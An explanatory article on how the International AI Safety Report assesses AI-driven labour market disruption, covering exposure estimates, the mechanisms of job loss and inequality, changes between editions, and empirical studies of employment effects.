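# Labour market disruption as a systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report

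## What the report says about jobs and why it calls the risk systemic

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications that summarise research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, their risks and how to manage those risks. The series began at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the British government helps run its secretariat.

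All four versions of the report published between May 2024 and February 2026 discuss the labour market. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated the members of its advisory panel. A shorter update came out in October 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026.

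The report is meant to inform policymakers and recommends no specific policy. Its writers had full discretion over the content and left the benefits of AI largely outside its scope. This matters for employment because the same tool can raise one person's pay and end another person's job. The labour section describes ways wages could rise, but it is in a chapter on risks and does not attempt a full account of gains and losses.

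### What "systemic" means here

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example through fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunctions are cases where a system fails or behaves in ways nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society. The 2025 edition defines them using a phrase from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government research body, as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". In the glossary of the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reworded the definition to cover risks that arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisational practices or the structure of society.

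Labour disruption counts as systemic because it can happen without anyone misusing AI and without the AI malfunctioning. A law firm that lawfully uses a model to draft accurate contracts may still hire fewer junior lawyers, and the effect on the profession depends on how many other firms do the same. Testing the model before release would reveal little about that effect. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, may not reliably predict changes in employment or wages, even when they are built from real work tasks.

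The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, defines systemic risk differently. In the Act, the risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and criteria such as the computing power used in training and the number of users help determine which models carry it. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, likewise concerns the providers of these models, so it does not cover an employer who replaces staff with AI.

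CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that the Code tells providers always to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Labour disruption is not among them, but providers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the broad types as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. A provider could plausibly count mass job loss as a risk to societal well-being.

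In finance, systemic risk usually means a failure that spreads, as when one bank's collapse leaves its creditors unable to pay their own debts. Bengio and the other writers describe an AI version of this in the interim report's discussion of market concentration. They warn that if several banks rely on one model, they may make similar choices and destabilise the market together. The argument about jobs doesn't depend on a chain reaction, because losses could build up slowly, one firm at a time, with every system working as designed.

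The label therefore describes how a harm would arise and doesn't indicate its size. In the 2025 edition, the same heading covers copyright infringement and energy use as well as employment. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that inclusion in their risk chapter "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". The key findings of the 2025 edition list large-scale labour effects among the risks for which evidence was "gradually emerging", separately from established harms such as scams. Experts interpreted that evidence differently. Some thought such risks were decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

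A country could also experience considerable labour market disruption with almost everyone employed. The glossary of the 2025 edition defines the term as significant changes in the availability of jobs, the skills they require, the distribution of wages or the nature of work.

### Exposure, and where the 60% comes from

The most prominent number in the labour section is an estimate of exposure, the degree to which AI could technically perform or assist with a job's tasks. Exposure can lead to automation, in which technology does a task with little or no human work, as when a translator's client switches to machine translation. It can also lead to augmentation, in which technology makes a worker more productive at a task the worker still does, as when another translator lets a machine write the first draft and finishes twice as many pages. Both translators count as exposed, so exposure alone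 does not indicate which of them will earn more next year.

About 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging economies are exposed in this sense. These figures come from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024), a discussion note by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff. The note draws on International Labour Organization data for 142 countries, according to Central Banking's *Generative AI set to profoundly change workforce*.

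According to an IMF presentation, the economists started from an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, which scores occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what AI can do. An occupation above the median score counts as highly exposed. The economists then added a score for complementarity, the likelihood that AI will support the worker instead of taking over. This score reflects factors such as the consequences of an error, the need for physical proximity, how routine the work is and how much training it takes. Finally, they counted the workers in highly exposed occupations, who made up about 60% of workers in advanced economies and about 40% both in emerging economies and worldwide.

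The presentation's examples show why none of this is a forecast of job losses. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, and the 60% includes both groups. Judges are exposed because much of their work consists of reading and reasoning, but laws and social norms protect them, and AI is more likely to help them than to replace them. Clerical workers have little such protection. According to the note, incomes could also surge for most workers if productivity gains are large enough.

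The 60% also depends on a median. An occupation counts as "highly exposed" if it ranks above the middle occupation, regardless of how much of its work AI can do. If AI improved equally at everything, the ranking and the 60% would stay the same. The calculation also leaves out what AI costs, how many firms adopt it and whether customers buy more when prices fall. The 2025 edition presents the 60% as the share of jobs that "today's general-purpose AI systems" could affect, but the index behind it is older than ChatGPT. The figure is best read as a rough guide to where AI is relevant to work, not a forecast of how many jobs will be lost or when.

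### What the 2025 edition claims

The 2025 edition says the AI of its time is likely to transform many existing jobs, create new ones and eliminate others. Bengio and the other writers expect the net effect to vary between countries, sectors and even workers in the same job. They also expect some displacement, meaning involuntary job loss, but are uncertain about its scale and timing.

The International AI Safety Report makes its stronger claim about possible future scenarios in which general-purpose AI outperforms humans on many complex tasks. In those scenarios, the effects on the labour market "would likely be profound". Some workers would benefit, but many others would likely face job losses or lower wages. The report adds that the disruption could be particularly severe if AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little or no human oversight, become able to complete longer sequences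 of tasks on their own.

"Likely" in that sentence applies to the consequences if the condition holds. The report gives no probability for the condition itself, and it describes a wide range of paths for AI capabilities as plausible. Readers who want a forecast have to estimate that probability themselves. For example, if the scenario has an even chance and "likely" means 70%, the chance of profound effects by this route is 35%. Someone who considers the scenario remote can accept the sentence and still expect little to happen.

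The condition is also loose, because it doesn't specify how many tasks count as "many" or whether a high test score is enough. This became a practical question before the edition was published. After the writing ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released early results for a model called o3, which beat many, but not all, human experts on some tests of programming and scientific reasoning. In a note added to the report, Bengio called the results relevant to the labour market but pointed out that there was no public information about what o3 could do in real work.

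The report says job losses depend on how capable AI models are, how widely businesses adopt them, and how demand for human labour changes once AI has made work more productive.

### How the wording changed between editions

The interim report of May 2024 is more dismissive of the worst case. It describes research on scenarios where AI does virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people, so wages collapse across many sectors, but says economists regard scenarios with such a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as "relatively fringe".

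The labour section published eight months later omits that remark. The International AI Safety Report 2025 instead calls it "controversial" to claim that automation may eventually push down average wages or employment. It also reports that some economists think widespread automation and falling wages are possible within ten years. It now treats the pessimistic view as part of the debate rather than as a marginal position. Both versions report, in almost the same words, that many economists expect new jobs, and more demand in sectors that AI has not automated, to make up for some or all of the job losses.

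In their October update to the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded that "aggregate labour market effects remain limited". Many people were using AI for some kinds of knowledge work, above all coding, but overall figures for jobs and wages had changed little. They did note declines for particular groups, such as young workers in occupations that use AI heavily. The update is consistent with the January claim, because it describes what existing AI had done so far, while "would likely be profound" refers to AI that beats people at many complex tasks.

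The 2026 edition makes a stronger claim about tasks than the 2025 edition did, and a weaker one about jobs. In 2025 AI had "the potential to automate" a very wide range of tasks. A year later Bengio and colleagues write that it "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", such as writing, programming and analysis. However, they no longer predict profound effects on employment themselves. They report that some economists expect modest effects, while others argue that wages and employment will fall significantly if AI surpasses human performance across "nearly all tasks". That condition is much harder to meet than the earlier "many complex tasks". The early evidence they cite shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers.

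The section's title also changed, from "Labour market risks" to "Labour market impacts". The new title suits a section that describes gains as well as losses, but it is weak evidence of a change in the report's position. The chapter is still called "Risks", and other headings changed in the same edition, such as "Reliability issues", which became "Reliability challenges".

The other sections on systemic risks changed more than the one on labour. The 2025 edition had six sections on these risks: labour, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has two, labour and a new one on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the whole report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. They kept the labour section,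 which suggests that they see AI's effects on labour as closely tied to how capable the best systems become. It does not mean that they ranked job losses above pollution or breaches of privacy.

### The economists involved

Several well-known economists advised on or reviewed the report. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, was a senior adviser to both full editions. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the IMF's research department advised on the interim report and the 2025 edition. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of advanced AI at the University of Virginia, informally reviewed the 2026 edition. Some contributors also produced evidence the report relies on. Felten, whose index underlies the IMF estimate, was a senior adviser in 2025, and Sam Manning, a member of the writing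 group for both editions, co-wrote another of the exposure studies they cite.

Being named in the report does not mean that the economists endorse it. The disclaimer in the 2025 edition states that the report does not represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The 2026 edition softens this slightly to "does not necessarily represent". The disclaimer matters on jobs because the economists disagree with one another in print. The 2025 edition cites Korinek's work for the view that widespread automation and wage declines could come within ten years, and a paper by Acemoglu for the view that no sudden jump in automation or productivity is imminent.

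## How automating cognitive tasks could cost jobs and widen inequality

Earlier waves of automation mostly replaced physical work, such as weaving, and routine computing, such as adding up accounts. They tended to raise average wages in the long run without permanently lowering employment. General-purpose AI can also do cognitive tasks, which involve processing information, solving problems, making decisions or creating. Past experience may therefore be a poor guide to its effects.

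Jobs disappear on a large scale only if all three factors in the 2025 edition (capabilities, adoption and demand for labour) are unfavourable to workers. A model that can draft a contract doesn't put any lawyers out of work until a firm uses it, and even then the firm may keep all its lawyers if cheaper contracts bring in enough new clients.

### How fast capabilities improve

The speed of AI progress matters because people adjust slowly. Over several decades, older workers retire and younger ones train for something else, so Bengio and colleagues expect gradual progress to affect wages in small steps. They warn that if AI became reliable and autonomous within a decade, wages could fall suddenly and many people could be forced to change jobs.

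AI agents are central to the faster scenario. A chatbot that drafts a market report still needs an employee to collect the data, check the draft and send it to the client. An agent could do all of these tasks. It also needs less supervision, which makes it cheaper. When competitors cut their costs this way, a firm has a strong reason to do the same.

Long tasks require high reliability at each step. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any error spoils the result, it will complete a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore turn a tool that needs constant checking into one that mostly works alone.

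The 2026 edition said that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human about half an hour. That figure is now out of date. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discussed an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. For a model released two and a half months earlier, the figure was five hours. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. It is also not directly comparable with the half-hour figure, because succeeding half the time is a lower standard than succeeding reliably. By December 2026, however, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's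 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a wider range of work, including floor plans, jewellery designs and animated advertisements. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance assignments. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and a project counts as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good.

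When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the latest score, 41.3%, for the model of that name. Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

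On this index, agents did not do worse on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that in mid-2026 agents still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Outside software, then, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it.

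A freelance project is also easier to hand over than most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. The research group Epoch AI has tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather context for itself. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

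Results from inside the AI companies are uneven too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times those seen in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those in Google's.

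AI agents are much closer than they were in January 2025 to meeting the condition set out in that year's edition of the report, that AI outperforms humans on many complex tasks. The evidence is strongest for work that starts with clear instructions and ends in a product someone can check. It is weaker for jobs that depend on knowing how an organisation works and what its managers actually want.

### How widely firms adopt AI

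Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, with about 53% of the population using it within three years of its launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Firms face obstacles that individual users don't. For example, an insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and reorganise the department around it. Earlier automation technologies sometimes took decades to spread through the economy because they required this kind of system-wide change.

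Unreliability also slows adoption. In fields such as medicine, where one serious error can outweigh months of saved labour, employers will want a person to check the output, which uses up part of the saving. Regulation and a preference for human-made goods could delay adoption too, even after AI is good enough to do the work.

Automation also has to be cheaper than the worker. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) estimated that firms would save money by automating only 23% of the visual tasks that computer vision could technically do, such as inspecting goods for defects. The estimate is weak evidence about chatbots and agents, though, because a firm often has to pay for a vision system tailored to one task, whereas many firms can share the cost of a general-purpose model.

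The Remote Labor Index shows how an AI system's reliability affects the cost of using it. The index's projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, or nearly $600 each. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If a client spent the full $150 on every attempt and could use 15.8% of the results, each usable project would cost about $950, more than the average professional's fee. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each would cost about $360.

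Someone must also work out which results to reject. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for this, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. The cost of checking could therefore protect some jobs for a while, even when the AI is cheap.

### How demand for labour responds

Experiments give some idea of how much labour AI saves. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave professionals writing tasks such as press releases. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work more highly. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant completed a coding task 55.8% faster.

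Gains are usually smaller in real workplaces. The 2026 edition gives a typical range of 15% to 30%, compared with 20% to 60% in controlled studies. Short experiments leave out the meetings, interruptions and tasks AI can't help with that are part of a job. But these early experiments also used much weaker models than those available now. Ali Merali found in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) that translators worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model assisting them.

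Saving labour does not necessarily reduce employment. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed per article by 30%. If sales stayed the same, 70 writers could do the work of 100. But if articles become cheaper, customers may buy more of them. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

If labour is the only cost and the publisher passes on the whole saving, the price falls to 0.7 times its old level, and sales are multiplied by 0.7^(−*e*). Since each article now needs 0.7 times as much labour, employment is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7^(−*e*), or 0.7^(1−*e*). The table shows the results for a publisher that started with 100 writers. Its last column assumes that labour was half the cost of an article and other costs stay the same.

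| Price elasticity (*e*) | Writers remaining if labour is the only cost | Writers remaining if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 76 |
| 1 | 100 | 82 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 89 |

When labour is the only cost, employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1. When labour is half the cost, the price falls by only 15%, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to keep all 100 writers employed. The same elasticity is needed if labour is the only cost but the publisher keeps half of the saving as profit. Elastic demand therefore protects fewer jobs than the simplest calculation suggests.

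The calculation also assumes that people still do 70% of the work. If an agent writes the whole article, extra sales create no jobs for writers, which is another reason agents matter so much to the argument.

Displaced writers might find work elsewhere, because AI can raise demand for labour in two other ways. One is growth in work that AI has not automated. Readers who pay less for articles can spend more on restaurant meals or home repairs, and a richer economy needs more people to provide them.

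The other is the creation of new tasks. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most US workers now have jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940. There are early signs that AI is having a similar effect. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects. But new tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI. The 2026 edition calls it uncertain whether AI will create labour-intensive tasks on a large scale.

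Employment and wages in an occupation can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), studied four decades of changes in the tasks that make up US occupations. Where automation removed the expert parts of a job, more people could do it, so employment rose and wages fell. Satellite navigation, for example, makes it easier to become a taxi driver but makes a driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable. Where automation removed the simple parts, the remaining work required more skill, so wages rose and employment fell.

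### Why displacement is harmful even if employment recovers

If 16 of the 100 writers lose their jobs and 16 electricians find work, total employment is unchanged. But the writers who lost their jobs may still be much worse off, because they can't quickly become electricians and their experience may count for little in a new occupation.

Studies of displaced workers have found wages 5% to 30% lower for as long as 20 years, even among people who found new jobs. For someone who used to earn $50,000, that is a loss of $2,500 to $15,000 a year.

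Job loss can also shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the employment records of workers in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s with later death records. Among men who had been with their employer for years, the death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. The effect then shrank, but 20 years later their annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. Men who lost more income tended to have larger increases in mortality. Other studies link job loss to depression, suicide and alcohol-related disease, and to worse educational outcomes for the workers' children.

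These findings come from earlier mass layoffs that AI didn't cause. Many of the Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs during an industrial slump, and people displaced in a growing economy might recover faster. But workers displaced by AI might recover more slowly if it makes their skills less valuable to every employer, because moving to another firm wouldn't help much. Some employers may respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff. That could harm people's careers too, but studies of long-serving workers who were laid off don't measure this effect.

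### How AI could affect inequality

AI could widen or narrow the pay gap between occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues rated work tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without reducing quality. In the US, exposure by this measure peaks in occupations that pay around $90,000 a year and is considerably lower in low- and middle-income ones. The gap will widen if AI mostly makes the exposed workers more productive, but it could narrow if AI mostly replaces them.

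The IMF note that gives the 60% exposure figure includes a simulation in which wage inequality between high- and low-income occupations in advanced economies rises by 10% within a decade. The 10% is a projection that depends on high earners benefiting from AI more than they compete with it, whereas the exposure ratings are data about AI.

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) attributes 50% to 70% of the increase in US wage inequality over four decades to falling relative wages among workers who specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. This is good evidence that automation can greatly change the distribution of wages, but it is a poor guide to who will lose from AI, because those workers were mostly in the middle of the wage distribution or below, while exposure to AI is highest among higher-paid workers.

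Within an occupation, AI often helps the least experienced workers most, which should reduce inequality. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer service agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled barely improved. The assistant appears to have passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern among management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023).

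This part of the argument has the most direct evidence about AI, but the experiments measured the quantity and quality of work, not long-run pay. They also tested AI as an assistant, and a system that can raise a beginner to expert level may, if improved further, do the work without the beginner. The 2025 edition therefore limits the finding to the AI capabilities of its time.

AI could also shift income from workers to the owners of capital. If a firm replaces an employee with software and keeps the saving, money that used to be wages becomes profit for the firm or its AI supplier. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, fell by about six percentage points worldwide between 1980 and 2022. The top 10% of earners typically receive most of the income from capital, so a further fall would probably make incomes more unequal. This argument rests mainly on theory and analogy.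 Most of the decline in the labour share came before generative AI, and economists also attribute it to causes other than automation, such as the growing market power of large companies.

AI could also widen inequality between countries, because rich ones may benefit first. They have more cognitive jobs, better digital infrastructure and more skilled workers. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Rich countries might also send less work abroad if AI can do it more cheaply at home. This would hurt countries that rely on exporting services such as customer support and copywriting. Freelancers can do much of that work from anywhere, so the rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are relevant.

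Data on exposure and adoption support the claim that rich countries have a head start. But the growth estimate comes from a model, and the loss of offshore work is still mostly a prediction. AI could also help skilled workers in poorer countries compete for better-paid remote jobs. In Merali's translation experiment, less skilled translators gained the most from better AI models.

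## What studies of employment have found so far

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had far more evidence on what AI could do to jobs than on what it had already done. Its direct evidence on employment came mainly from a study of freelancers on a single website and a survey of businesses about their staffing.

### The evidence in the 2025 edition

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) uses the work histories of 92,547 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short projects. It applies a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in work among writers, proofreaders and copy-editors after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and subtracts the change among freelancers in less affected fields. The difference is the effect of ChatGPT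 if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path.

By this measure, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%. The average freelancer in the sample earned $171 a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss would be about $9.

For the first result, Hui and colleagues counted the jobs that freelancers took, and the 2% is a gap between two groups of freelancers rather than a fall in the total. The 2025 edition instead describes it as a 2% drop in the number of writing jobs posted. The 2026 edition no longer says "posted" but still leaves out the comparison.

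The 2% probably also understates the loss. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 10% of its usual level, and writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these figures imply a fall in jobs of more than 10%. The estimates probably differ because the paper uses logarithms of job counts that are zero in most months, which makes its result hard to read as a percentage.

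In a revised version of their paper, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found similar losses among designers and artists after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Highly rated and highly paid freelancers did no better than the rest, and may have done worse. This fits the experiments in which AI helped novices most, because a client has less reason to pay extra for an expert if a beginner with AI can do nearly as well. However, the data leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, and don't show whether the freelancers found work elsewhere.

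The other study, *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, covered the whole US economy. It used about 164,500 responses to a Census Bureau survey of businesses between December 2023 and February 2024. Among firms that used AI, 26.6% had used it for tasks that workers previously did, but most of these had replaced only a small number of tasks. Only 5.4% of firms that used AI reported that it had changed their total employment.

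The 2025 edition adds that more than half of those changes were increases. This is barely true, since 2.8% of the firms using AI reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease, a difference smaller than the survey's margin of error. The percentages are also shares of firms, so a company that dismissed 500 people has the same weight as one that hired a single assistant. Only 3.7% of US businesses used AI in September 2023, so roughly one in 500 had changed its headcount because of it.

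The 2025 edition also cited *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by the MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, as evidence that AI had greatly increased scientists' productivity. MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025 after an internal review, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had acknowledged in a footnote, had taken their concerns to the university and advised others not to rely on the findings.

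In its labour argument, the 2025 edition used this paper in only one passage, to suggest that general-purpose AI might speed up research and development in more fields. None of that edition's claims about job losses, wages or inequality depended on the paper, and the labour section of the 2026 edition doesn't cite it.

### Studies that found no overall effect

The 2026 edition could draw on much larger studies. The most detailed comes from Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version of this research, reports a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers.

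Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use chatbots, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day and for firms that had invested in training. An earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) had ruled out effects larger than 1% and estimated an average time saving of 3%.

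Work did change in ways that pay and hours don't measure. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, although people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, whether or not they use a chatbot.

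The 2026 edition cites the wrong paper for the Danish finding of no effect. It cites *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), an earlier survey of who uses ChatGPT and why. The finding is in the same economists' other paper.

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale studied the US occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. They used a dissimilarity index, the percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. For example, if clerks fell from 10% to 8% of the workforce and care workers rose from 10% to 12%, the index would be 2%.

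Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the labour market was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the difference began before AI was common at work, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The researchers also found no clear link between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment, though large-scale automation should have shrunk the most exposed occupations. An index of occupations can't detect some kinds of harm, such as a firm replacing two junior programmers with two senior ones, because the number of programmers stays the same.

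### Studies that found fewer junior jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age and exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and July 2025, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while the number of older workers in those occupations grew. The young workers' employment fell by 13% relative to that of workers the same age in less exposed jobs, after allowing for changes at each firm.

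The decline has since deepened. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which published the study, reported in an August 2026 revision that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. This figure is comparable with the earlier 6%, not the 13%, because it doesn't subtract the change in other jobs. The lab now updates its main results every month and considers the question unsettled.

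Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), studied the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to bring generative AI into its business. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, and they did not dismiss more of them.

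In Britain, Klein Teeselink's *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) found that firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring after ChatGPT's release, particularly for junior positions. This is weaker evidence of AI's effect on hiring, because the study groups firms by the kind of work they do, not by whether they use AI.

Changes in freelance work have been larger, in both directions. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted the job advertisements on a freelance platform into 116 groups of skills and compared demand for each with its previous trend. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine learning programming, which is used to build AI systems, rose by 24%. The people who lost work didn't necessarily move into machine learning, since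 a translator can't take it up in a few months and the study also found that demand for novices fell.

### How both findings can be true

Most of these results are compatible, because young workers in exposed occupations are such a small part of the workforce that even a large fall in their employment barely affects the total. Suppose they make up 3% of all workers. If their number falls by 11% and nobody takes their place, total employment falls by only about 0.3%. Hiring of older workers could easily offset a loss of that size. Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, also wrote one of the papers that the 2026 edition cites as evidence of no overall effect.

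A slowdown in hiring also appears first among young workers. People leave the 22–25 age group every year as they turn 26, and only new hires can replace them. A firm that stops recruiting graduates will soon have far fewer young employees, even if it never dismisses anyone. Its total headcount may hardly change for a year or two.

The Danish and US studies disagree on one point, whether early-career employment fell more at firms that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that it had fallen in Denmark too, in occupations such as software development, customer support and marketing, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that US adopters cut back on juniors more than other firms did.

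The results may differ partly because the studies define adoption differently. A Danish workplace counts as an adopter if it encourages its staff to use chatbots, which costs little. A US firm counts only if it recruits specialists to build AI into its operations, which suggests that it is reorganising work around AI. But firms that recruit such specialists may also be unusual in other ways. Many are probably technology companies, which had other reasons to hire fewer juniors after 2022.

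### Other explanations for the junior decline

ChatGPT's effects on employment are hard to measure because two other economic changes were under way when it was released. The US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, were beginning to cut back. Either change could have reduced junior hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI, even without ChatGPT.

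Brynjolfsson and his co-authors respond to the first problem by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If higher interest rates make a firm cut all junior hiring by a tenth, both groups shrink equally and the comparison shows no effect. They also repeat the analysis without technology firms, and again without computing occupations, to address the hiring boom, and the decline remains in both cases.

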